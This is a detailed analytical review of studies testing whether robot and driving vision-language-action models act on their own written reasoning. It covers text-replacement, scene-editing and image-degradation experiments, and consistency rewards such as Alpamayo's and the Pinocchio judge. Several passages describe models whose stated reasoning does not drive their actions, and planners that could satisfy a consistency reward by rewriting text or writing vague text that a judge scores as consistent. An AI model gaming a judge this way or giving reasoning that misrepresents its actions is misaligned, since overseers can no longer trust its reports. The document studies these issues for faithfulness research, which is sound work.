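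The choice of replacement names also matters, because most of the 29 objects aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so the false text often named an absent object. Trinh and colleagues replayed five episodes of the stove task with a correct instruction and altered reasoning. The robot still turned on the stove in the three episodes where the text named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk). It failed in the two where the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and handled that instead.

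This is only a hint, because two failures placed at random among the five episodes would match the cream cheese cases one time in ten. If the pattern is real, the average loss of 20.8 points mixes harmless edits with very harmful ones, and the model relies on object names more than the average indicates.

One earlier result doesn't fit well with this. Trinh and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning so that it sounded plausible but was wrong, including about the target object, and success fell by only 0.5 points across the 40 tasks. The first version of the study attributes the small drop to the rewrites still mentioning objects in the scene. But if naming visible objects is what misleads the robot, those rewrites should have been especially harmful, unless they often left the correct target in place.

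### Changing one kind of claim at a time

Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, but always left the instruction correct. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text. Some edits inverted only one kind of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". For each edited text, they checked whether the gripper command in the next ten movements differed from the original run.

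| Text given to the model | Task success | Gripper command differs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 86% | – |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| Action choice inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | 25.8% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The edits also didn't detectably change how far the gripper moved towards the target object. The average differences were at most 1.3 millimetres.

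The inverted action choice is the most informative case because a robot that followed "release" whenever it should grasp would fail at almost every task. The tested robot still succeeded in 91% of episodes. Even 100 episodes are enough to rule out strong reliance on the action words.

The gripper column is harder to interpret. Karnik and colleagues conclude from it that the actions depend on the text, but not in the intended direction. However, the robot carried out the altered movements, so a small difference early in an episode could delay its grasp slightly and change the gripper command at that moment. The study also has no paraphrase control. Removing the text changed the gripper command about as often as inverting the action choice did, so these figures don't show that the meaning of the action words has any effect.

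#### Stated intentions and finger movements

Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's stated intentions with its finger movements in a larger set of 1,509 episodes. These came from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the textures and lighting of the LIBERO scenes and adds distracting objects. DeepThinkVLA succeeds so often in the standard scenes that improvements would be hard to detect.

When the text announced a grasp or a release, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and didn't noticeably move in 76.1%. Much of this apparent disagreement may be due to timing. The text usually names the next goal, such as picking up the bottle, and the arm may need several sets of ten movements to get there.

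The contradictions were concentrated in statements about releasing. In summarizing this result, Karnik and colleagues refer to reasoning that commits to "release or open". If their keyword search counted "open the drawer" as an intention to open the gripper, closing the fingers around the drawer handle would have counted as a contradiction.

#### Correcting the text automatically

To test whether better reasoning leads to better actions, Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a partly written text would be correct. When it predicted an error, the system favoured words that made a correct text more likely. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices from 68.8% to 85.9%.

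Correcting the text barely changed task success, which went from 78.9% to 78.3%, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures. The share of grasp and release statements that matched the finger movement rose from 9.0% to 14.0%, but this could have happened because the text was more accurate, even if it didn't influence the fingers.

The same method worked better on the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. In 888 simulated drives, correcting the reasoning reduced the average distance from the human path by about 5%. The collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. In 300 difficult drives, it fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers had selected those drives because the uncorrected model strayed far from the human path, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt. But a real benefit is more plausible because a rival method, which chose the best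 of four complete texts, left the collision rate in the same drives at 15.3%.

### How both results can hold

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that words for actions and directions have little effect on DeepThinkVLA's success. The instruction usually implies the action, and once the gripper is around a bottle, the images show that the fingers should close. Karnik and colleagues also found that the model does well without any text, which matches Yin and colleagues' results with masked text.

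The 47.8-point effect doesn't conflict with these results, because it comes from episodes in which the instruction was wrong, a situation Karnik and colleagues never tested. Their inverted object identities are closer to the altered reasoning that lowered success by 20.8 points in LIBERO-Goal, but their episodes were probably spread over all four suites. About a quarter of their larger set came from LIBERO-Goal. If the 100 episodes had the same mix, a 20.8-point loss in that quarter would reduce overall success by about 5 points, which is about the smallest drop they could rule out.

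The small sample does not fully explain the difference. Trinh and colleagues' first version reports an average loss of 8.3 points over all four suites after replacing object names. That is outside the confidence interval for Karnik and colleagues' object edit, which runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Differences between the edits may explain the rest. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in the text, whereas Karnik and colleagues changed only the claims about an object's identity, which may have left the correct name elsewhere in the passage.

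The studies disagree more clearly about random text. It lowered the score of Yin and colleagues' model by nearly 12 points on average, while gibberish caused no detectable loss in Karnik and colleagues' test. The way testers generate meaningless text evidently matters, perhaps because some random words happen to name objects.

The studies also used different measures. Task success can show that the robot went for the wrong object, but it misses changes in movement that the robot later compensates for. Finger movements capture those changes but give little information about which object the robot was trying to reach. A better test would use LIBERO-Goal, name only objects in the scene, and record whether the robot carries out the goal in the altered text. The evidence so far suggests that DeepThinkVLA uses its text somewhat to choose an object, but hardly at all to decide how to move its gripper.

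### When people corrected the reasoning

An earlier experiment found a much larger benefit from corrected reasoning. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to control a real robot arm and to write a plan, the current step, a direction of movement and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. On three of the hardest tasks, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, the model succeeded in only 32% of attempts.

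The researchers then let a person interrupt each attempt once with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include the comment, and the robot continued with the corrected text, which stayed fixed for five steps. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points, to 80%.

Two models that wrote no reasoning received the same kind of help through their instructions and benefited less. This suggests that written reasoning gave people a better way to influence the robot. But the person also supplied new information when the robot needed it, and the robot never received rewritten text without that information. The experiment therefore shows that corrected text can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much the robot relied on its own text the rest of the time. Zawalski and colleagues warned that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they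 found that its reasoning and actions often matched.

The content of the text may help explain why correction worked so much better here than in DeepThinkVLA. "Move right", together with the position of the gripper, nearly determines the next movement, whereas with "Pick up the cream cheese" the model has to work out almost all of the movement from the images.

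## Changing the scene to see whether text and action respond

Text replacement keeps the images fixed and changes the reasoning. A tester can instead change what the model sees, let it write new reasoning text and a new plan, and compare both with the originals. If the tester erases a pedestrian from the images, the text should no longer mention the pedestrian and the car should no longer brake.

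Even a perfect result would not show that the text drives the action. Changing the scene changes their common cause, so the test shows only whether the text and the action each respond to the scene. Model A in the toy example would pass, because both of its parts respond to the new image.

### What each outcome can show

| Text | Plan | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The text drives the plan, or the image drives both |
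| Changes | Stays the same | The plan makes little use of the text, or the new text calls for the same movement |
| Stays the same | Changes | The image affects the plan without a change in the words |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model missed the change, or the change didn't matter |

The most informative outcome is a plan that changes while the text stays identical. The text can't have caused that change, so the image must have affected the plan without going through it.

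To find out what carried the change when both outputs respond, a tester can combine the altered images with text replacement. Suppose a model's plan covers 6 metres when a pedestrian is in the lane and 20 metres after the tester erases the pedestrian. The tester then also pairs each set of images with the text written for the other one:

| | "Stop for the pedestrian" | "Continue, the road is clear" |
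|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian visible** | 6 m | 8 m |
| **Pedestrian erased** | 17 m | 20 m |

In this invented example, changing the images while keeping the old text accounts for 11 of the 14 metres, and then changing the text accounts for the other 3. An ordinary scene-change test would produce only the 6-metre and 20-metre results, which would fit equally well with a model that plans entirely from its text. None of the studies below reports results for the two mixed cells, where the images come from one scene and the text from the other.

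### Erasing the object that the model mentioned

Manalu and colleagues removed objects from real recordings in PhysicalAI-AV and reran AutoVLA, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on the edited recordings. They chose each object from the model's reasoning text. If the text was "Slow down for the stopped truck", they erased the truck. They left out DriveLM because most of its scenes lack a single removable object that a model's text would give as the reason for its action.

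To erase the named object, the researchers used software to find it in the first frame where it was visible, outline it, and follow the outline through the remaining frames of every camera that showed it. They corrected the outlines by hand, then compared three programs for filling in the background, using ratings from five people. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5 and the next best program 3.65, largely because ObjectClear also removes shadows, reflections and glare. A model could infer an erased car from the red glow of its tail lights, so the researchers discarded cases where such traces remained.

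This left 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The car's past motion, the other priors and the random seeds stayed the same.

In all of these cases, the new text no longer treated the erased object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images and not just from habits of phrasing. But the trajectory did not always change to match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's original text described nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. After the truck was erased, the text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

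Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs, but they don't report how often the mismatches occur. Movements as small as nudges are also hard to identify with certainty by inspection.

Some plans may also have failed to respond because the record of past motion was left unchanged. If the car has already slowed down behind a truck, erasing the truck clears the road in the images, but the car's past positions still show the braking. Song and colleagues' tests with false speeds showed that such information can strongly affect a plan. A simulator could avoid the conflict by rerunning the whole approach without the truck.

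Manalu and colleagues don't describe a control in which they erased something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a parked car on the far side of the road. Such a control would also make the test stronger. If erasing the irrelevant object changed the text and the plan just as often, some of the responses would come from the editing itself.

Testing objects chosen from the text can show that a mentioned object matters to the model, but it can't reveal an object that affects the plan and is never mentioned. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses a method that could reveal such objects. It erases one object at a time from a front-camera picture and measures how far each removal moves the path planned by Alpamayo 1, so readers can compare the effects of different objects in a scene. However, the model receives a single still picture and blank images from its other cameras, which is far from its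 normal input.

Testers can also add objects, as Foutter and colleagues did when they painted hazards into images.

### CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models know which parts of a scene matter, and whether their plans respond when those parts change. It sorts the visible objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups:

- **Active** objects affect the car now. Without them, its speed, acceleration or heading would be different. An example is the green light that lets the car proceed.
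- **Dormant** objects don't affect the car but could do so within half a second through one realistic move, like a pedestrian about to step onto a crossing.
- **Distractors** are visible but irrelevant, like a car parked on the far shoulder.

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the groups for 3,189 moments of driving, and human reviewers checked every moment and corrected 46% of them, mostly by changing an object's group. When two people labelled 50 moments independently, their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 overall but only 0.63 for separating dormant objects from the rest, which requires guessing what a pedestrian or driver intends to do.

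The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 815 of these moments. In one question, the reader must choose what is mainly allowing the car to turn left: the green light, a tanker in the opposite lane, a car behind or an empty crossing. Reviewers answered 365 of the questions without knowing the official answers, and their answers differed from the official ones on only three.

#### How well the models answered

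The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, had the highest accuracy at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing.

A score that low usually has causes besides ignorance. The benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, and ORION got 0% on the multiple-choice questions, probably because of a formatting problem. A tendency to favour "yes" or "no" also affects the score, since 83% of the questions are yes-or-no questions. ORION correctly rejected irrelevant objects as the cause of the car's behaviour in 94% of cases, but scored only 30% on questions about active objects. A model that mostly answered "no" would produce a similar pattern.

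#### Changes described in words

For the second part of the benchmark, the researchers created 1,000 reference trajectories that show how the car might drive if the scene were different. In 209 cases, the change happens in the future, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing during a turn. In the other 791, the model has to work out how the car would have driven in the preceding moments if something had been different.

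The benchmark describes these changes only in words and leaves the images unchanged. A model asked about the pedestrian still receives pictures of an empty crossing, along with the car's real past motion. A model that stays on the original path may therefore be giving more weight to the images than to the hypothetical description, which would be sensible on a real road. The test measures whether a model can plan for an imagined scene, and a model that does badly at this could still respond well to a visible pedestrian.

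The table shows results for some of the models. Errors are average distances from the reference path, in metres. The last column is the share of all hypothetical cases in which the plan stayed essentially the same.

| Model | Question accuracy | Error, real scene | Error, future change | Plan unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 | – |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 23.0% |
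| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 98.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 | 4.30 | 89.0% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34.0% |

WiseAD's plans changed appropriately in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the next best model. However, WiseAD answered fewer questions correctly than it would have by guessing.

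*CausalDriveBench* classes some models as frozen and others as swerving wildly, based largely on the ratio between the error for a future change and the error in the real scene. This ratio is a poor measure of movement. If a model's normal error is 0.5 metres and the reference path for the changed scene lies 4 metres from the original one, a model that keeps its original plan will have an error of about 4 metres and a ratio of about 8, which looks like a violent swerve. RecogDrive's ratio of 3.61 puts it partly among the swerving models, although 89% of its plans didn't change. Measuring the distance between a model's plans for the two scenes would avoid this confusion.

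#### What a correlation across 13 models can show

Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error is about −0.1. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that language and planning are statistically decoupled.

Thirteen models are too few to establish this. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation $r$ and add a margin that depends on the number of models $n$:

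$$\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}=-0.10\pm0.62$$

Converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.48. The data are compatible with anything from a strong tendency for models with better answers to drive more accurately to a moderate tendency in the opposite direction. Several of the models share an underlying language model, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The correlation also uses errors in the real scene, where nothing has changed. For the 209 future changes, the published figures give a correlation of 0.30, so models with better answers had slightly larger errors. The interval is again very wide, from −0.30 to 0.73.

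More models would narrow the interval, but a comparison between models still couldn't show what happens inside any one of them. If 13 models all planned strictly from their text but differed in how precisely they converted "slow down" into a path, their question accuracy might have no correlation with their trajectory error. Conversely, if larger models were better at both answering and driving, the correlation would be strong even if no model used its text to plan.

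A better analysis would test whether a single model's plans change correctly more often when its answers are right. The benchmark collects an answer and a plan for the same hypothetical change, so the necessary data exist. In the benchmark's results for Alpamayo 1.5, the answer was a mismatch in 57.4% of cases and the plan changed appropriately in 16.8%. The researchers infer that the model's plans move the right way even when its answers are wrong. But the two percentages add up to less than 100%, so the cases with wrong answers and the cases with appropriate plan changes might not overlap.

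#### How far to trust the reference trajectories

Nobody can record how a driver would have reacted to a pedestrian who wasn't there, so the reference trajectories are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the car's position at half-second intervals, while software checked its lane position and looked for collisions and abrupt movements. Another program smoothed the result. A final audit removed 177 of 1,177 trajectories because they led to a collision or left the permitted lanes.

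These checks make the references physically plausible, but many other responses would be just as plausible. The checks don't allow the car's speed to change by more than 1.5 metres per second between positions, which limits braking to 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 6 metres per second would then need at least

$$\frac{6^2}{2\times3}=6\text{ metres}$$

to stop. A model that braked twice as hard would stop after 3 metres. Over the six positions that the benchmark scores, the two paths would be 2.25 metres apart on average. That is more than WiseAD's average error, so a model could get a poor score for a safe emergency stop.

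The references are therefore more useful for checking the direction of the model's response than its size. If the reference slows down and the model's plan speeds up, the model has probably made a mistake. But if both slow down by different amounts, the error in metres doesn't show which response is better.

### Noise, darkness and fog

Two studies of Alpamayo R1 degraded the images instead of changing their content. The model should then mostly keep the same text and plan, unless the images become so poor that the car should drive more cautiously.

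Mayumu and colleagues found an average consistency of 48.3% across 300 outputs from 100 scenes in PhysicalAI-AV. Only 42.5% of the reasoning matched what was in the scene, and the model missed 94 pedestrians. They also report a trajectory fragility of 97.7% under mild changes to the images.

If 97.7% is the share of plans that changed, we can't learn much from it about a link with the text. Suppose the text changed in 40% of cases. Since only 2.3% of the plans stayed the same, the text and the plan would both have changed in at least 37.7% of cases, even if they were unrelated. To test whether they change together, the threshold for counting a plan as changed must be one that a good share of the plans don't cross.

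In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) provide such a threshold and a much larger sample. They applied eight degradations to each of 1,996 recorded scenes: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening, and light and heavy fog. This gave 15,968 comparisons between a clean and a degraded run. The car's motion data stayed intact, according to *When and How Severely* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers.

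The text counted as changed if even one word differed, but 98.9% of the changed texts had a different action word or a different reference to an object. In one case, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" became "keep lane", with the explanation that nothing needed attention.

#### Whether text and plan changed together

When the text changed, the plan moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same. These are not distances between matching points on the two paths. The measure combines all 64 points:

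$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t-\tilde p_t\rVert^2}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives a typical distance per point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The researchers call a change unsafe if it exceeds 5 metres, or about 0.6 metres per point. They describe such changes as large enough to cross several lanes, which overstates them considerably.

The published rates imply approximately these counts:

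| | Plan moved by more than 5 m | Plan moved less |
|---|---|---|
| **Text changed** | 4,529 | 914 |
| **Text stayed the same** | 2,471 | 8,054 |

The text and the plan tended to change together (kappa = 0.56). The plan crossed the threshold in 83% of cases where the text changed and 23% of cases where it didn't. But in 2,471 cases the plan changed while the text stayed exactly the same, which is evidence that the images can affect the plan without altering the text.

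Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 across the eight degradations between how often the text changed and how far the plans moved. This adds little evidence that the text drives the plans, because stronger noise makes both outputs worse. They acknowledge that the link is "correlational rather than causal" and that the text and the trajectory may both depend on shared internal representations.

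Ambiguous scenes could be another common cause. If it is unclear whether the car ahead is in the model's lane, a little noise may change both the description and the plan. This could explain why the association between text changes and plan changes was strongest for the mildest degradations. With the weakest noise, plans moved 12.8 times as far when the text changed as when it didn't, compared with 2.7 times as far with the strongest noise.

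The random numbers that R1 uses to choose its words and build its trajectory may also have contributed. The researchers reset the seed before each run and argue that this removes random variation. But if both steps draw from the same sequence, a text with more or fewer tokens leaves different random numbers for the trajectory. The plan would then change along with the text, even if neither the text nor the degradation influenced it. Using a separate seed for each step would rule this out.

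#### Error and movement in the dark

Darkening the images changed 39% of the texts but raised the average error by only 0.05 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj interpret this to mean that the reasoning changed while past motion kept the trajectory near its original path. But in their results, 51.7% of the plans moved by more than the threshold, which contradicts this interpretation. The average error can stay nearly the same when plans move, because a plan can change without getting further from the human driver's path, for example from slightly too fast to slightly too slow.

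The distinction also matters for their proposal to use changes in the text as an alarm. The alarm would have flagged 65% of the plans that moved beyond the threshold and 10% of the others. But a plan that moved is not necessarily worse, and a car on the road has no clean version of a foggy image to compare with. The researchers suggest comparing the texts from successive moments instead, but haven't tested this.

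#### Suppressing the text

In one part of the study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj did intervene on the text. They removed R1's reasoning by limiting it to a single token of output before it planned. The average error over clean and degraded images was 2.33 metres without the text and 2.06 metres with it. The text helped most with lane changes, where it reduced the error by 0.91 metres.

This shows that the trained model plans better when it can write first, but not that it uses what it writes. The single token may have hurt R1 by leaving its usual reasoning slot almost empty. That would fit the tests by Manalu and colleagues, in which R1 responded strongly to deleted text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they would need filler of the same length to tell the two explanations apart.

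## Whether training for agreement makes actions depend on reasoning

If a model's actions always agreed with its reasoning text when it acted on that text, disagreement would at least show that the model wasn't acting on it. Foutter and colleagues set out this argument formally, then trained a driving model with agreement as part of its reward. Such training can raise agreement a lot, but it is much less clear whether it also makes the actions depend on the text, because the developers measured agreement afterwards and did not replace the text to see whether the actions changed.

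### Inconsistency as evidence against a causal chain

The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, such as "yield, keep lane". It then outputs a path $a$. They define a faithful planner as one in which each item depends only on the one before it, starting from the observation $o$:

$$o\to z_1\to z_2\to z_3\to a$$

For a pair of items $u$ and $v$, let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks:

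$$F=R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

Their proposition is that if the planner is faithful in this sense and the judge of consistency is never wrong, then $F=1$ for every output. A single output with $F=0$ would therefore rule out a pure causal chain. For example, if the decision is "stop" but the path continues at full speed, something other than the decision must have shaped the path.

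The chain makes the very strong assumption that the images affect the action only through the text. The models in the replacement tests all have a direct route from the images to the action, as does the planner that Foutter and colleagues trained. Their design therefore already rules out the chain, and finding inconsistency only confirms this.

Assuming a perfect judge is also unrealistic. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of consistent pairs, and its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent planner would pass all five checks only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5\approx0.77$).

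The proof also assumes that each step carries out the previous one correctly, which Foutter and colleagues don't list as an assumption. A planner that steers right whenever it writes "turn left" would violate it. Its path depends entirely on its text, but every turn is inconsistent with that text. Model B in the toy example has a milder version of the same fault.

Foutter and colleagues point out that the converse of the proposition is false. A planner like Model A could pass every check without using the text to compute its path.

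The strength of a match between a model's text and its action as evidence that the model acts on its text depends on how often a model that ignores its text would match anyway. If that probability is $q$, and a model that acts on its text always matches, one match multiplies the odds that the model acts on its text by $1/q$. The odds double if $q$ is 0.5, but rise by only about 5% if $q$ is 0.95. Training for agreement can raise $q$, because two separate parts of the model can both learn to give the matching answer. If it does, a match after training is weaker evidence that the model relies on its text than a match before training.

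### Relying on the text while disagreeing with it

Low agreement doesn't rule out partial reliance. Suppose a planner's acceleration depends 20% on the text and 80% on the images and past motion. The text calls for braking at 2 metres per second squared, but the other inputs favour speeding up at 0.6:

$$0.2\times(-2)+0.8\times0.6=+0.08$$

The car speeds up very slightly, so the action doesn't match the text. If a tester changes the text to call for speeding up at 2 metres per second squared, the car speeds up at $0.88$ metres per second squared. That increase of 0.8 would put the car 3.6 metres further ahead after three seconds. The text clearly affects the action, even though the other inputs outweighed it.

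Alpamayo 1.5 seems to be a similar case. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it had a lower agreement score than ORION but responded more strongly to the meaning of its reasoning text.

### Alpamayo's consistency reward

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward for agreement. Software converts the planned path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning text. Under fixed rules, the reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't identify a decision in the text.

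NVIDIA combined this with a reward for reasoning, in which a large model grades the reasoning text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reasoning in the dataset. Another reward scores how close the path is to the human driver's, how smooth it is and whether it leads to a collision. The table shows the results for a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average error (ADE) | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
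|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training with only the reasoning reward made the text much better, but agreement fell and the path became slightly less accurate. If the path had depended heavily on the text, better text should have led to better paths. The only sign of this was a lower rate of close encounters.

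Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85, the 37% improvement that NVIDIA reports. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5 while the paths became more accurate, so the paths probably changed to match the text more than the reverse. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but the model may have learned to choose better paths directly from the images, with the text serving only as a guide during training.

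*Alpamayo-R1* explains that RL works through action tokens, which the language model writes in the same sequence as its reasoning, but on the road a separate action expert produces the path. Even if RL made the action tokens depend on the reasoning text, a tester would still have to check whether the action expert's path did too.

### Changing the text to fit the action

A reward for agreement doesn't favour changing the action over changing the text. Suppose a human driver slowed down in a scene, and the model generates four outputs for that scene. For simplicity, each reward below is 1 or 0.

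| Text | Path | Agreement | Text matches recording | Path matches recording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow | Go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go | Slow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go | Go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agreement reward is the same whether the text and path are both "go" or both "slow". With this reward alone, a model that was going to drive on could earn it by changing its text to match. The other two rewards prevent this by tying both the text and the path to the recording. But they also let a model earn all three rewards without any link between its text and path, since two separate parts that each imitate the recording will agree with each other.

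The best argument that the reward could make the path depend on the text comes from ambiguous scenes, such as the evenly split junction described earlier. If the model chose its path separately from the text there, the two would often disagree, so strengthening the link between them would increase the reward. However, the model could also reach full agreement by always writing "left" and always going left. Both solutions earn the same reward, and only replacing the text would tell them apart.

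The separate rewards for paths and descriptions in the DriveMind experiments didn't provide even this incentive.

### High agreement with wrong decisions

*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter set of rules. The model fills in fixed fields for the critical objects, the available lanes and its intention, then chooses a manoeuvre such as "stop" or "change lane left". For example, the rules require the model to stop if it has reported a red light for its lane, and forbid it from changing into a lane it has described as blocked. They also penalise braking without a stated reason.

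| Training | Correct decisions | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, no driving training | 13.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, no driving training | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, supervised | 70.7% | 62.2% |
| RL only | 42.5% | 85.8% |
| Supervised, then RL with the rules | 80.1% | 97.2% |

Training with the rules worked well for both the consistency between reasoning and action and the correctness of decisions. The untrained models were more consistent than the supervised one, but they chose the wrong manoeuvre more than 80% of the time. RL without supervised training also produced high consistency, but fewer than half of the decisions were correct. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to whether decisions are correct.

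The same rules supplied the reward and the final score, so the 97.2% measures how well the model learned those particular rules. The joint verdict of two human annotators had matched the rules on 96.2% of 585 training annotations (kappa = 0.73). On six sets of unusual scenes, such as night driving and roadworks, the model's consistency fell to 85.2% on average. If the decision followed from the text, the two should stay consistent even when the text misdescribes an unfamiliar scene. The drop could mean that part of the usual agreement arose because familiar images affected the text and the decision in the same way.

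Like Alpamayo-R1, the planner learned from explanations written in hindsight. A large model chose the manoeuvre and then wrote a rationale for it, and the software put the rationale before the manoeuvre in the planner's training data.

### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether RL improves reasoning and driving together. An annotator compared Alpamayo's reasoning texts from before and after RL on 200 recorded scenes, and judged whether the text had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version had the lower driving error along the road and sideways.

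Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text had also improved. But it often improved when both texts misdescribed the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. When the two texts were similar, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not they matched the scene. The version without RL did better only when the text had changed and both texts were wrong.

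This suggests that much of the improvement in driving didn't come from better text. The evidence is limited because dividing 200 scenes into six groups leaves some groups small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the text's effect on either version. For example, a path can improve because the model follows the same text more precisely.

### A learned judge of consistency

Foutter and colleagues built a judge called Pinocchio to reward more than a match between decision and path. They collected 40,000 outputs, a quarter from each of four sources: recordings with written reasoning, the planner's own outputs, outputs with one part swapped for a part from another scene, and outputs where a language model had inserted a contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each of the five links as consistent or inconsistent, and a smaller model learned to reproduce these labels.

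Four people labelled 100 of the outputs to test Gemini. Excluding ties, Gemini matched their majority label in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link, with kappa between 0.52 and 0.83. Agreement was weakest for the link involving the justification. The formal definition compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini was told to compare it with the image.

Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on consistent and inconsistent cases, was 0.87 overall. It was highest for whether the justification supports the decision (0.94) and lowest for the justification's link to the scene (0.78).

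During training, the planner's reward included the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, so a single bad link lowers the reward sharply. Five links with a probability of 0.9 each total $-0.5$, whereas four at 0.99 and one at 0.01 total $-4.6$. The other parts of the reward were the negative average error in metres and a term for using the right format. The bad link would therefore lower the reward by as much as about 4 metres of extra error.

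#### Results on German roads

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They also trained the same starting model with other rewards. They used Gemini to judge the consistency of the results.

| Reward after supervised training | Average error (ADE) | All five links consistent | Path fits decision | Path fits justification |
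|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to recorded output | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the highest overall consistency, especially on the links to the path, but also about 4% more path error than the accuracy reward alone. The reward for similarity to the recorded output did better on whether the scene description fits the image (76.9% against 69.2%).

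The accuracy reward raised overall consistency by almost 16 percentage points without any reward for consistency. The simplest explanation is that the text already described the recorded manoeuvre fairly often, and the paths moved closer to the recording, so text and path matched more often because both resembled it. RL reinforces the whole output, so it may also have strengthened the model's use of helpful text, but that isn't needed to explain the increase in agreement.

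Two features of the scoring make Pinocchio's advantage harder to interpret. Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini also graded the final test, so the planner may partly have learned to write text that Gemini grades as consistent. Gemini's instructions also count a justification as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about movement. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing less specific text, such as "Proceed with appropriate caution." Counting the specific claims before and after training would show whether this happened.

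The absolute percentages also depend on Gemini's mistakes. If Gemini misjudged consistent links as often as it disagreed with the human majority, and its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent planner would pass all five checks only about 56% of the time. That is below Pinocchio's measured 61.4%, so Gemini's errors must be rarer on consistent links or tend to occur together. The comparison between rewards is more reliable than any single percentage.

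### Rewarding reliance directly

One of the alternative rewards in the same study comes much closer to measuring reliance. Foutter and colleagues call it ADE-Swap. It keeps the image and the model's path fixed, but replaces the justification and decision with ones that imply a different manoeuvre. The reward compares how probable the model considers its own path with its original reasoning $z$ and with five replacements $\tilde z_k$:

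$$r_{\text{swap}}=\tanh\!\left(10\left[p(a\mid o,z)-\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}p(a\mid o,\tilde z_k)\right]\right)$$

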